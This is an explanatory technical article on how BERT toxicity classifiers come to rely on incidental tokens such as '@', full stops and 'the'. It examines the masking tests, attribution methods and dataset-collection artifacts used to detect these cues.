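# Punctuation, handles and function words as cues in toxicity classifiers, and the masking tests that detect them

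## How a toxicity classifier can learn the wrong cue

A toxicity classifier is a model that labels text as, for example, "toxic" or "non-toxic". Detectors of hate speech and offensive language are similar models. Websites use these models to remove comments or to decide which ones a human moderator sees first, and developers train them on posts that people have labelled. The definition of "toxic" varies between collections of posts. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, used Wikipedia discussion comments, which counted as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave the discussion.

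The label ought to turn on insults, threats and slurs. It sometimes turns on much less. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, hid tokens such as a full stop, an "@" or the word "the" from a classifier of tweets, and its label changed far more often than when they hid a random token. A token is the unit of text a model reads: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Punctuation, user handles and function words such as "the" are incidental tokens, meaning that none of them expresses abuse by itself. (Punctuation that a writer puts inside a slur to get it past a filter is a separate problem, since there the mark disguises an abusive word.)

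The result alone has three possible explanations. The model may have learned a shortcut from its training data. The placeholder that hides a token may change the model's output, whichever token it replaces. Or some of these tokens may carry real information about abuse. For example, "you" might, because people who attack someone often address them directly.

### From text to label

The tweet classifier was a version of BERT, a neural network for language that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google. The design, a pretrained network with a small classification layer on top, is old by the field's standards, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast classifiers, still describes it.

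A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens for the network. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, in which common words have their own entries, while rarer words are split into fragments. In an example from Google's notes to the BERT code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), the name Philammon becomes "phil", "##am" and "##mon", where the two hash signs mark a continuation. Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer*, the documentation of a later reimplementation, specifies that every punctuation character becomes a separate token. A full stop therefore occupies a position in the sequence, as a noun does, and an experimenter can hide it and leave everything else in place. A handle such as "@sam" is split into the "@" and the name. Some versions of BERT also convert all text to lower case, which removes the difference between a post in capitals and the same post in lower case but keeps the exclamation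 marks.

Training then runs in two stages. The first, pretraining, needs a lot of text but no labels. BERT used 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and adjusts the network to predict them from the words on either side. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a placeholder, [MASK], replaces 10% with random tokens, and leaves 10% unchanged. Given "the man went to the [MASK]. he bought a [MASK] of milk", the network should predict "store" and "gallon". BERT's pretraining also included a second task, judging whether one sentence really followed another. Because the program picks tokens at random, the network also gets practice at predicting full stops and articles. It learns to treat [MASK] as a sign that a specific token is missing, rather than as an empty space.

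Fine-tuning, the second stage, turns this general network into a classifier. A special marker token stands at the head of every text, and the network's final vector for that marker, C, serves as a summary of the whole. In the smaller of the two original BERT models C is a list of 768 numbers. The developer adds one output layer, a matrix W with one row of 768 weights for each label, and computes

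softmax(CWᵀ)

The product gives one score per label, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. With three labels, it needs 2,304 new weights in addition to about 110 million pretrained ones. Fine-tuning adjusts all these weights together to raise the probability of the label that human annotators gave each training post.

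The [MASK] placeholder does not appear in fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch with pretraining, and they left some of the selected tokens unmasked in pretraining to reduce it. A fine-tuned classifier tested on text containing [MASK] was therefore trained on no labelled examples that contained it.

### A label flip

This example uses an invented tweet, "@sam you left the gate open again.", and a classifier with the labels "hate speech", "offensive" and "non-toxic". The probabilities below are also invented.

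| Text given to the classifier | Hate speech | Offensive | Non-toxic | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| @sam you left the gate open again. | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.45 | offensive |
| [MASK]sam you left the gate open again. | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.54 | non-toxic |
| @sam you left the gate open again[MASK] | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.47 | offensive |

A masking test replaces a chosen token with [MASK] and records whether the predicted label changes, which is called a label flip. Masking the "@" flips the label, while masking the full stop only changes the probabilities slightly. The flip rate is the share of tested texts in which a label flip occurs.

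A flip rate is a coarse measure because it depends both on how much the token affects the model's output and on how many of the tested texts were already near the decision boundary. Here, the "@" accounted for a nine-point drop in the probability of the offensive label, which flipped the label because the tweet was close to the boundary. The same drop would not change the label of a tweet that started at a probability of 0.95.

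### What makes a cue spurious

The first label in the invented example is clearly wrong. But if handles appeared mostly in quarrels in the training posts, a classifier could produce that label by doing what its training rewarded.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues give this a definition that compares two distributions. Let f(x) equal 1 if a text x has some feature, say an "@", and 0 if it does not, and let y be the label. D is the distribution that the training data came from, including the way somebody collected the posts and the way annotators labelled them. D* is the ideal distribution: the task that the developer would actually like the model to learn. The feature f is a spurious cue if f(x) and y correlate in D but not in D*. Suppose that 60% of the training posts with an "@" have a toxic label, against 40% of those without. If careful labelling of the posts on the site itself would find toxic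 ones equally common in both groups, the "@" is a spurious cue. (The paper's own word is "artifact". It also applies the term to abstract patterns such as word overlap between two sentences, whereas everything that follows concerns single tokens.)

D and D* can start to differ when the data is collected. The corpus behind the tweet experiment began with a search for about 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that 19,190 of its 24,783 tweets are labeled "offensive", 1,430 "hate speech", and only 4,163 neither. That makes 83% of the collection toxic, a share no ordinary stream of tweets would have. A search of this kind can also tie the labels to other habits of the people who use those terms, including how they punctuate.

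Fine-tuning reduces errors on D without access to D*, so the classifier learns cues that reduce those errors, whether or not they are spurious. Ordinary testing doesn't catch the problem. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses the example of film reviews, in which the name "Spielberg" correlates with praise because reviewers liked many of his films. A held-out set of reviews from the same source contains the same correlation, so a classifier that relies on the name scores well, but it can misclassify negative reviews of a bad Spielberg film.

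The weak point of the definition is that nobody possesses D*. As a stand-in, Pezeshkpour and colleagues ask the reader to imagine well-trained annotators who label texts sampled carefully from the place where the model will work. Even that leaves open which annotators. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which the annotators who held more racist beliefs, as measured by a questionnaire scale, tended to let anti-Black posts pass and to call posts in African American English toxic. Whether a correlation would vanish in D* is in practice something people argue for, with evidence where they can find it. (One theory cuts the argument short by holding that in language tasks every correlation between a single token and a label is spurious.)

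### Three claims in one

The statement "The classifier has learned that '@' means toxic" combines three claims: that "@" correlates with toxicity in the data, that the model uses this correlation, and that using it is a mistake. These claims need different evidence, since a model does not always use a correlation in its data, and using one is not always a mistake.

Counting can show that a cue correlates with a label in the data, but it takes an experiment on a model to show whether that model uses the cue. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, on pairs of sentences to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the contradiction label were ten times as high (an odds ratio of 10) when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", yet neither model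 depended on this pattern. Of the ten patterns they carried forward from the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both models were trained on the same sentence pairs. Correlations in the data therefore only identify candidates, and which of them become shortcuts (spurious cues that a trained model actually uses) depends on the model.

A classifier can also depend on a word that doesn't correlate with the label. The word "not" could be equally common in positive and negative film reviews, but masking it in "not good" should still change the prediction.

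That leaves the claim that using the cue is a mistake, and neither counting nor experiments on the model can settle it. Ravuru and Srivastava call an attribute spurious, in their formal definition, whenever its presence shifts the probability of a label in the training data. Taken literally this would condemn "enjoyable" as a cue for a favourable review. Their own discussion draws the line elsewhere. In two collections of film reviews they found ten words apiece with odds ratios averaging about 5, and they note that sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. (They also report that the model depended on none of the 13 words they could test. But their edits removed a word while preserving the sentiment of the review, so the praise or blame had to survive in other words, and the result is thin evidence that sentiment words do not matter to the model.)

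Spurious correlations are harder to define in toxicity data than in film reviews. Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* that the biases in sentence-pair tasks come mostly from how people made the data, while those in toxicity data are grounded in the social dynamics of the world. The two-distribution definition therefore fits toxicity data less well. If posts that name a minority are abusive more often than other posts, the correlation also holds in D* and is not spurious under that definition, but a classifier that flags every mention of the group is still making an error. Wang and Culotta's criterion covers this case, because it counts a correlation as genuine only if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. The name of an ethnic group fails that test however strongly it correlates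 with toxicity. Human annotators applied the criterion word by word with 96% raw agreement, but they judged a list of strongly predictive words, not full stops.

A masking test provides evidence only about whether the classifier relies on a cue such as "@". If replacing "@" with [MASK] flips the label, either the prediction depended on "@" or the classifier reacted to [MASK] itself. The flip doesn't show whether "@" correlates with toxicity in the training posts, or whether it should.

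### Earlier cases: identity words and dialect

The best-known examples of wrong cues in toxicity classifiers are now dated, though *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* still relies on them in its case against automated moderation. Dixon and colleagues found in 2017 that early versions of a Wikipedia comment classifier, a convolutional network older in design than BERT, gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly one comment in ten was toxic, more than half of the comments containing the word must have been toxic. Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data reduced the bias with almost no loss in overall performance. Sap and colleagues then showed that dialect, as well as words for groups, can be a wrong cue. In the tweet corpus described above, the estimated probability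 that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on that corpus wrongly called 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect offensive, against 9.0% for white-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five different Twitter datasets. The labels were partly at fault. When Sap and colleagues told annotators what dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators called fewer of the African American English tweets offensive. Zhou and colleagues compared correcting labels with correcting models on another Twitter corpus, and found that correcting labels worked better. Their unmodified classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% of harmless tweets in African American English. The best of the automatic debiasing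 methods reduced this to 13.7%, and relabelling 954 training tweets as non-toxic reduced it to 12.7%.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues followed up on the dialect studies by looking for individual tokens that might have caused tweets to be misclassified. They used the tweet corpus in which Sap and colleagues had measured the bias.

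## The masking experiment on tweets

The masking test was a small part of a larger project by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who first posted their paper in July 2021. They compared tools that help developers find spurious cues without knowing in advance what to look for, and tried them on four tasks. For film reviews and sentence pairs, earlier researchers had already identified a cue, so the team could check whether each tool found it. For tweets and a set of reading-comprehension questions, no cue was known, so anything the tools proposed needed a separate test, which for the tweets was masking. The figures below are from the version published in May 2022 in the *Findings* volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

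### The corpus and the classifier

Thomas Davidson and three co-authors released the tweet corpus in 2017. It contains 77.4% offensive tweets, 5.8% hate speech and 16.8% non-toxic tweets, based on counts from Sap and colleagues.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained the classifier on 5,000 tweets, a fifth of the corpus. They used 2,000 for validation (checking the model during development) and 2,000 for testing. If the training set kept the corpus's proportions, it contained roughly 3,870 offensive tweets, 840 non-toxic ones and only 290 of hate speech.

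The fine-tuned BERT model reached an accuracy of 91.1%, about what other researchers had reported for BERT on this data. A program that called every tweet offensive would score 77.4%, and one that got every hate speech tweet wrong and everything else right would score 94.2%. A model can therefore have high accuracy on this corpus and still do poorly on the rarer labels. On 2,000 tweets, 91.1% also leaves about 178 errors, and the team looked through errors like these for cues that might have misled the model.

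### Scoring the tokens of a misclassified tweet

The first tool was feature attribution, which scores each token of a text by how much it contributed to the prediction. The simplest version uses a gradient. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, e. If s is the probability of the predicted label, the gradient of s with respect to e measures how quickly s would change if those numbers changed slightly. A large gradient means the prediction is sensitive to that token.

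Gradients can miss tokens that matter. Suppose a tweet contains two insults, and either one alone is enough to make the classifier certain. Let u and v run from 0 (insult absent) to 1 (insult fully present), and let the probability of the toxic label be

s = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v)

The gradient with respect to u is 1 − v. When both insults are present, v equals 1, so this gradient is zero. The gradient with respect to v is zero for the same reason, so the method would assign no importance to either word.

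Integrated gradients, the version that the team preferred for the tweets, avoids this by starting from a blank input and adding up the gradients on the way to the real one. In the example, u and v rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to u falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the way, so its average is one half. Each insult gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, which is exactly the difference between the probability for the full tweet and the probability for the blank. For a token with numbers e and a blank input with numbers b, the general formula is

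(e − b) · ∫₀¹ ∇s(b + α(e − b)) dα

where α marks the position on the path from blank to tweet, and all the tokens of the tweet move along it at the same time.

### Tracing the error to the training tweets

Feature attribution can only identify tokens in the misclassified tweet, but the cause of the error may lie in the training data. The team therefore used instance attribution, which scores whole training examples by their effect on a given prediction.

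The standard method, the influence function, estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Let g_t be the gradient of the classifier's error on the tweet in question, this time with respect to the model's weights, and let g_i be the same gradient for training tweet i. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error. Up to a sign, the influence of tweet i is

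g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

The full calculation is impractical for a network with BERT's 110 million weights, so the team included only the last layer. In *Introducing Gradient-Based Methods and Diagnostic Benchmarks to Trace Errors*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the tweet experiment, Pezeshkpour (2022) reports running times of about five minutes per test example with the top five layers and less than a hundredth of a second with the last layer alone. In the dissertation's experiments on film-review sentences and sentence pairs, leaving out H hardly changed the ranking of the training examples.

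That makes it possible to see what the score measures. Without H, and for the output layer W that turns the summary vector C into label scores, the formula reduces to a product of two similarities:

[(p_t − y_t) · (p_i − y_i)] × [C_t · C_i]

Here p is the classifier's list of label probabilities for a tweet, and y is the list with a 1 for the tweet's label and 0 for the others. A training tweet has a large influence if the network represents it and the test tweet similarly, and if p differs from y in the same direction for both.

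Under the formula, training tweets that the classifier fits badly can dominate the ranking whatever the test tweet is, because their values of p − y are large. Pezeshkpour measured this problem by using training examples as test cases, because a good method should rank each example as the most influential on itself. The ordinary influence function did so for 0.01% of a set of film-review sentences. The relative influence function (RIF), which corrects for the size of a training example's effect on the model, did so for 95.8%. The team used RIF on the tweets.

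Pezeshkpour and colleagues read the influential tweets and noticed that the ones behind misclassifications differed from the ones behind correct classifications, but they could not work out what was odd about the ones behind misclassifications.

### Training-feature attribution

Their own method, training-feature attribution, combines the two kinds of score. It first finds the influential training tweets and then scores the tokens inside them. It scores them by taking the gradient of a training tweet's influence with respect to the numbers that represent the tweet's tokens. A token scores highly if a slight change in it would make the training tweet much more or less influential. In the simplified formula, such a token strongly affects either the tweet's summary vector or the classifier's error on the tweet.

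The paper gives a made-up example in which a classifier wrongly marks "yo! that's sick" as toxic. Instance attribution retrieves the training tweet "shut up!", which is labeled toxic. A developer looking at that tweet would probably blame the words, but training-feature attribution highlights the "!", which the two tweets share.

The method can also flag a token that stood out in training tweets but does not appear in the misclassified tweets. This is useful for abstract patterns, but it weakens the link between a suspect token and an error.

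The team chose RIF with plain gradients after testing nine tools and combinations on the two tasks with known cues. On film reviews that contained a numerical rating, this combination put the rating among its top five tokens 98% of the time, against 78% for integrated gradients alone. It did much worse on sentence pairs, where the cue was word overlap between the two sentences. Its top token was an overlapping word in only 37.9% of cases, compared with 80.9% for a combination based on simple distance between summary vectors. The film-review result is more relevant to the tweets because their suspected cues are single tokens, like the ratings.

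### Two lists of suspects

Scores for one tweet prove little, so the team aggregated them over the misclassified tweets. For feature attribution, they collected the tokens that scored highest in those tweets. For training-feature attribution, a program takes the k% most influential and the k% least influential training tweets for each misclassified tweet, picks out the highest-scoring token in each of those training tweets, and counts how often each token comes up. With 5,000 training tweets and k at 10, the value the team used for film reviews, each misclassified tweet would add 1,000 tokens to the count.

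The team then ignored every token that appears in a lexicon of hate speech. Those words do indicate toxicity, so they cannot be spurious cues under the paper's definition. What remained at the top was:

- from feature attribution: the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&";
- from training-feature attribution: "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

Only "@" and "you" are on both lists, so there are ten suspected cues in all. Eight are incidental tokens. The other two, "white" and "trash", are ordinary content words that the lexicon did not filter out, although together they form an insult.

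The lists should be read with some caution, because a count of top-scoring tokens favours common tokens, and full stops, "the" and "you" are among the most common in English. Pezeshkpour and colleagues sort the tokens by frequency and do not describe dividing by how often each one occurs in the corpus. They also do not give the corresponding lists for correctly classified tweets. If "the" and "@" also headed those lists, the classifier would be sensitive to them in general, and there would be less reason to blame them for the errors.

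As a cross-check, the team ran two calculations that use only the data and no model. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a token w and a label y occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, y) = log [ p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y)) ]

If a token occurs in 10% of tweets and a label applies to 20%, they would coincide in 2% of tweets by chance. If they coincide in 4%, that is twice the expected rate, so the PMI is log 2. The other calculation, the competency score, comes from the theory that every correlation between a single token and a label is spurious. It is a test statistic that measures how far the labels of texts containing a token depart from an even split, relative to the departure expected by chance in a sample of that size.

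Both calculations ranked "is", the full stop, "trash" and "the" highly. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took this as validation, but it is weak evidence. Over three quarters of the corpus is labelled "offensive", so unless the competency calculation corrects for the imbalance, almost any common token will be split very unevenly between the labels. PMI does correct for it, but high PMI scores are easier to reach with the rarer labels. Around 83% of the tweets are toxic, so a token that occurred only in toxic tweets would coincide with toxicity just 1.2 times as often as chance predicts, while the ratio for a token that occurred only in non-toxic tweets would be about 6. The team does not report the scores or which label each token went with, so a high rank for the full stop could mean that it marks harmless tweets.

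### Can people find cues with these tools?

The paper's one test of whether the tools help people used film reviews instead of tweets. The team planted cues in the training data so that certain words practically determined whether a review was positive. In one version, they inserted neutral adjectives into positive reviews. In another, they replaced the names in positive reviews with a few common first names. In a third, they left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. The planted words no longer predicted the label in the test reviews, so a model that had learned them made mistakes.

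Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning then tried to identify the planted words. Each did three tasks, one with each tool, and each task showed ten reviews that the model had misclassified. The students could also type in their own text and see how the model labelled it.

| Tool | Correct identification of the planted words | Queries to the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
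| Influential training examples only (RIF) | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted tokens in the review (integrated gradients) | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution (RIF with gradients) | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only influential examples mostly gave up early, which matches the team's own experience with the tweets. Training-feature attribution did best, but students using it still missed more than half of the planted words, even though they knew there was something to find. The cues were also far stronger than any that punctuation is likely to provide in real tweets. The study has no condition in which a tool highlights a word that the model does not depend on, so it does not measure the rate of false alarms, which is the worry when a tool highlights a full stop.

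### What happened when the team hid the tokens

An attribution score is an estimate, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that training-feature attribution inherits the known problems of the methods it combines. They therefore end their procedure with a direct test, in which they edit the data and check whether the predictions change. They masked each suspected cue in tweets that contained it. For comparison, they masked a random token, which flipped the label 1.8% of the time on average over ten runs. The last column of the table gives each flip rate divided by this baseline.

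| Masked token | Tool that flagged it | Flip rate | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "white" | training-feature attribution | 33.3% | 18.5 |
| "you" | both | 13.6% | 7.6 |
| "the" | feature attribution | 12.7% | 7.1 |
| "is" | training-feature attribution | 12.5% | 6.9 |
| full stop | feature attribution | 12.1% | 6.7 |
| colon | feature attribution | 11.1% | 6.2 |
| "@" | both | 10.5% | 5.8 |
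| "!" | training-feature attribution | 7.6% | 4.2 |
| "&" | feature attribution | 7.1% | 3.9 |
| "trash" | training-feature attribution | 5.0% | 2.8 |
| random token | – | 1.8% | 1.0 |

Masking each suspect token flipped more verdicts than the random baseline. For the eight incidental tokens, the flip rates range from 7.1% to 13.6%, with an unweighted average of 10.9%, about six times the random rate. Masking the word "the" changed the verdict on about one tweet in eight, though a competent reader would have little reason to judge those tweets differently without it.

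The order of the tokens in the table is more surprising than their gap from the baseline. Masking "trash", the only one that is derogatory by itself, flipped fewer labels than masking "the" or the colon. Each of the three function words flipped more labels than any punctuation mark, and "!", the mark in the paper's illustration, came near the bottom. "Trash" may rank low because tweets containing it may well contain other abuse, which keeps them far from the decision boundary even when the word is masked. The table therefore cannot be used to rank tokens by how strongly they influence the classifier.

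The experiment also does not show that the new method, training-feature attribution, finds better suspect tokens than the older and simpler feature attribution. The six tokens from feature attribution have an average flip rate of 11.2%. The six from training-feature attribution average 13.8%, but without "white" their average falls to 9.8%.

Masking "you" changed more labels than masking any other incidental token, but 86.4% of labels still stayed the same. The classifier did not generally depend on these tokens, but in a substantial minority of cases it depended on them or reacted to their replacement.

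### Details missing from the published account

The description of the masking test consists of a few sentences and the table. Pezeshkpour's dissertation reprints both with the same numbers and no further detail. Several of the missing details affect how much one can conclude from the flip rates.

The number of tweets behind each figure is unclear. "White" has a flip rate of 33.3%, which could mean 100 flips in 300 tweets or one flip in three. It is also unclear which tweets the team edited. The general procedure is to edit the validation data, but the suspected cues came from misclassified tweets. Testing only those tweets would probably produce more flips, because a classifier tends to be less certain when it is wrong.

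Pezeshkpour and colleagues also don't report the direction of the flips. They write that the model appears to rely on "@", "you" and the other tokens "to predict toxicity". That would be right if hiding the token turned toxic predictions into non-toxic ones. But if hiding a full stop turned non-toxic predictions into toxic ones, the model was using the full stop as a cue for harmlessness, which is the opposite of what they write. The mix of labels in the corpus gives a rough indication of the direction. Only about 17% of the tweets are non-toxic. If tweets containing "you" have the same mix, and the classifier gets that mix about right, a flip rate of 13.6% consisting only of flips to toxic would mean that about four fifths of the non-toxic predictions flipped. That seems unlikely for "you". The argument is weaker for tokens such as the full stop, which may be more common in harmless tweets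 than in the corpus as a whole.

Some flips may also have left a tweet toxic. The corpus has three labels, but the paper discusses its results in terms of toxic and non-toxic tweets and does not specify which set of labels the flip test used. If the test used all three, a change from "offensive" to "hate speech" would count as a flip. A moderator might care about that change, but it would not show that a colon determines whether a tweet is classified as acceptable or abusive.

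Many tweets contain several full stops, and some end in a row of exclamation marks, but the account doesn't make clear whether the team masked every occurrence. If the team did, the edit to a tweet ending in "!!!" replaced three tokens, and the natural comparison would be with masking three random tokens instead of one. The account also omits how the team drew the random tokens, including whether they came from the same tweets as the suspects and whether they could include slurs from the lexicon. The phrase "over 10 runs" is ambiguous, since a run could be a new draw of random tokens or a newly trained classifier. The account gives no number of runs or margin of error for the flip rates of the ten suspects.

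The paper also omits two results that bear on the test's original purpose. The team was looking for tokens that might explain why the classifier misjudged tweets, especially the errors that Sap and colleagues had found in African American English. If "@" causes an error, hiding it should correct the error, but the paper does not report how many flips led to the right label. It also gives no separate flip rates for tweets in African American English, and no count of how often those tweets contain the ten tokens. The evidence links the tokens to the classifier's predictions but does not show whether they are related to the dialect bias that prompted the search.

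## First view: the flips reveal a learned shortcut

The most natural explanation of the flips is that the classifier learned to use "@", the full stop and the other tokens because of accidental patterns in how its training tweets were collected. This requires that the tweets contain such patterns, that the classifier learned them during fine-tuning, and that the finished classifier uses them in its predictions. The corpus gives good reason to suspect that the patterns exist, but the evidence about fine-tuning comes from other datasets.

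### Where the tweets came from

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, started with a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech on the website Hatebase. They searched Twitter for these terms and found 33,458 users who had tweeted them. They then downloaded those users' timelines, which held 85.4 million tweets, and randomly sampled about 25,000 of the tweets that contained a listed term. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet, and each tweet received the majority label.

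Every tweet in the corpus therefore contains a listed term, including the harmless ones. Davidson and colleagues found that the tweets their classifier rated most likely to be harmless had entered the sample through terms such as "charlie" and "bird", which people rarely use as slurs. The non-toxic tweets in the released file include one about a baby monkey's bath and one about eating an Oreo. A classifier trained on this corpus gets no ordinary sample of harmless tweets, and learns to distinguish insults and sexual slang from tweets that use a listed term harmlessly.

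These two groups of tweets probably differ in more than their vocabulary. An account that posts animal pictures is likely to punctuate differently from friends trading song lyrics. The original paper gives only a limited hint of such differences. Tweets with higher readability scores were more likely to count as harmless, but the team set the sentence count in the readability formulas to one for every tweet, so the scores reflect the length of words and tweets and not the use of full stops. The team also gave its classifier counts of mentions (an "@" followed by a handle) and retweets, but did not report how much weight the classifier put on them.

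The annotators may also have added accidental patterns to the data. They were told to consider the context and not just the words, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that some of them skimmed. Annotators labelled one tweet "hate speech" when it asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" name of the Redskins, an American football team. If annotators react to single words, whatever usually surrounds those words also predicts the label.

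### Retweets, ampersands and handles

The released file shows the punctuation more directly. The corpus's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, is titled *hate speech offensive* and displays the first hundred rows. The first five tweets all open with a run of exclamation marks, then "RT @" and a handle, usually followed by a colon and somebody else's words. People forwarded tweets by hand this way, with their own reaction in front. In many other rows, the forwarded tweet is in quotation marks and begins with "@", the handle and a colon.

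The header of a retweet identifies who wrote the text and expresses no abuse, but it contains two of the suspected cues, "@" and the colon. The forwarder's reaction often adds a third, "!". These may all be parts of a single cue. If the classifier had learned a pattern common to retweets, masking either the "@" or the colon would disrupt that pattern, and both tokens would show raised flip rates.

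That still requires retweets to be more toxic than other tweets in the corpus, and the hundred visible tweets show no sign of this. Six of the 53 that contain an "@" are labeled non-toxic, compared with one of the 47 that don't. If anything, the "@" is associated with the non-toxic label here. These tweets are a poor sample, though, because the rows are sorted by their first character and nearly half are short quotations, many apparently from songs. The full file is public and a complete count would take minutes, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not report one.

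The "&" could have an even more trivial origin. Web software often stores "&" as "&amp;amp;" and an emoji as a numeric code that begins with "&amp;#". BERT's tokenizer would split either code into pieces, and the first piece would be "&". If the team's copy of the corpus contained such codes, a good share of its ampersands would come from emojis, and the classifier could have used "&" as a sign that a tweet contained an emoji. The copy displayed on Hugging Face has normal emojis and ampersands, and the six rows with an "&" use it to mean "and", so this origin is possible but unconfirmed.

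A classifier could also use handles as a shortcut, by learning that tweets mentioning a certain person are usually offensive. The sample comes from whole timelines, so the same people turn up repeatedly. Even in the first hundred rows, four handles each appear in two different tweets. Relying on handles would raise the classifier's score on test tweets from the same corpus, just as relying on "Spielberg" raises scores on held-out film reviews.

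The corpus of abusive tweets that Waseem and Hovy released in 2016 contains extreme examples of such accidents. Nine accounts wrote all the tweets labelled racist, while more than 600 wrote the rest. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse in that corpus, because the search for sexist tweets had brought in many complaints about women who commentate on football. Nobody would expect this association to hold in tweets generally. This is the clearest precedent for the shortcut view because the cause of the correlation is known. But both words describe a topic and punctuation does not, so a search could link punctuation to toxicity only indirectly, through the habits of the people whose tweets it finds.

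### Why a small skew in a full stop counts

A full stop cannot be a strong cue, because it occurs in tweets of every kind. The argument that it could still be a shortcut comes from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which is also the source of the competency score that Pezeshkpour and colleagues calculated.

They begin with an assumption about what it takes to understand language. In a "competency problem", no single feature gives any information about the label. If x_i is the presence of a word and y is the label, then p(y | x_i) is the same for every label: one half if there are two. Their example is "amazing" in a film review. The word is more common in favourable reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view the meaning lies in how words combine,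 and any correlation between one word and the label is spurious. (The assumption is disputed, especially for tasks in which some words really are evidence.)

Real datasets depart from this ideal, and Gardner and colleagues model the departure as selective rejection. Imagine a person who draws texts from an unbiased source. Whenever a text contains a certain token and has the label "non-toxic", the person throws it away with probability r and draws again. Half of the texts with the token are toxic, and the person keeps all of them. The other half are non-toxic, and the person keeps a share 1 − r. Among the texts that remain, the toxic share is

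1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r at 0.1, 52.6% of the remaining texts with the token are toxic. Collecting more data in the same way makes this deviation from 50% easier to detect but does not remove it.

To detect it, they use a z-statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the token occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the token carried no information. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, which shrinks as n grows. The table compares two invented tokens in a corpus of 5,000 tweets, half of them toxic. The PMI column uses natural logarithms.

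| Token | Occurrences | Toxic share | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare word | 25 | 80% | 0.47 | 3.0 |
| full stop | 5,000 | 54% | 0.08 | 5.7 |

PMI ranks the rare word far higher because it measures only the size of the skew. The z-statistic ranks the full stop higher because a four-point skew over 5,000 occurrences is much less likely to be due to chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, so they used a stricter threshold of roughly 5, which, of these two, only the full stop would exceed.

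Their results on real data favour common words in the same way. In a large collection of sentence pairs labelled "follows", "contradicts" or "neither", the two words most significantly tied to "neither" were "for" and "to", and the top word for "follows" was "there". No reader would pick these words as clues. A holder of the shortcut view would understandably add "the", "is" and the full stop to the list, particularly since the competency score and PMI both ranked those three tokens, along with "trash", highly in the tweets.

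Applying the statistic to the tweets raises two problems, however. Gardner and colleagues removed all punctuation before calculating it, so they have no result for full stops. They also counted each appearance of a word in a text as a separate observation. This is harmless for most words, but one tweet in the released file opens with more than a dozen exclamation marks, and the formula would count each one as independent evidence for the same label. If a mark always came in runs of nine, z would be three times too large.

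The uneven labels matter more, because the formula for three labels sets p₀ at one third. A full stop that occurred 5,000 times, 77.4% of them in "offensive" tweets, would match the corpus as a whole and have no connection with the label, and it would still score

z = (0.774 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 5,000) ≈ 66

If p₀ were set to the corpus's own rate of 0.774, the score would be zero. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not report which value they used.

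### Do models pick up skews this small?

Gardner and colleagues also tested, without a placeholder, whether models learn these correlations. They gave two fine-tuned relatives of BERT single-word inputs, placing each word once as the first sentence and once as the second, with the other sentence left empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores with the 50 with the lowest. On the large collection of sentence pairs, the high-scoring words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 7.9 for "neither" and 12.5 for "contradicts". On a dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference was 2.2 points.

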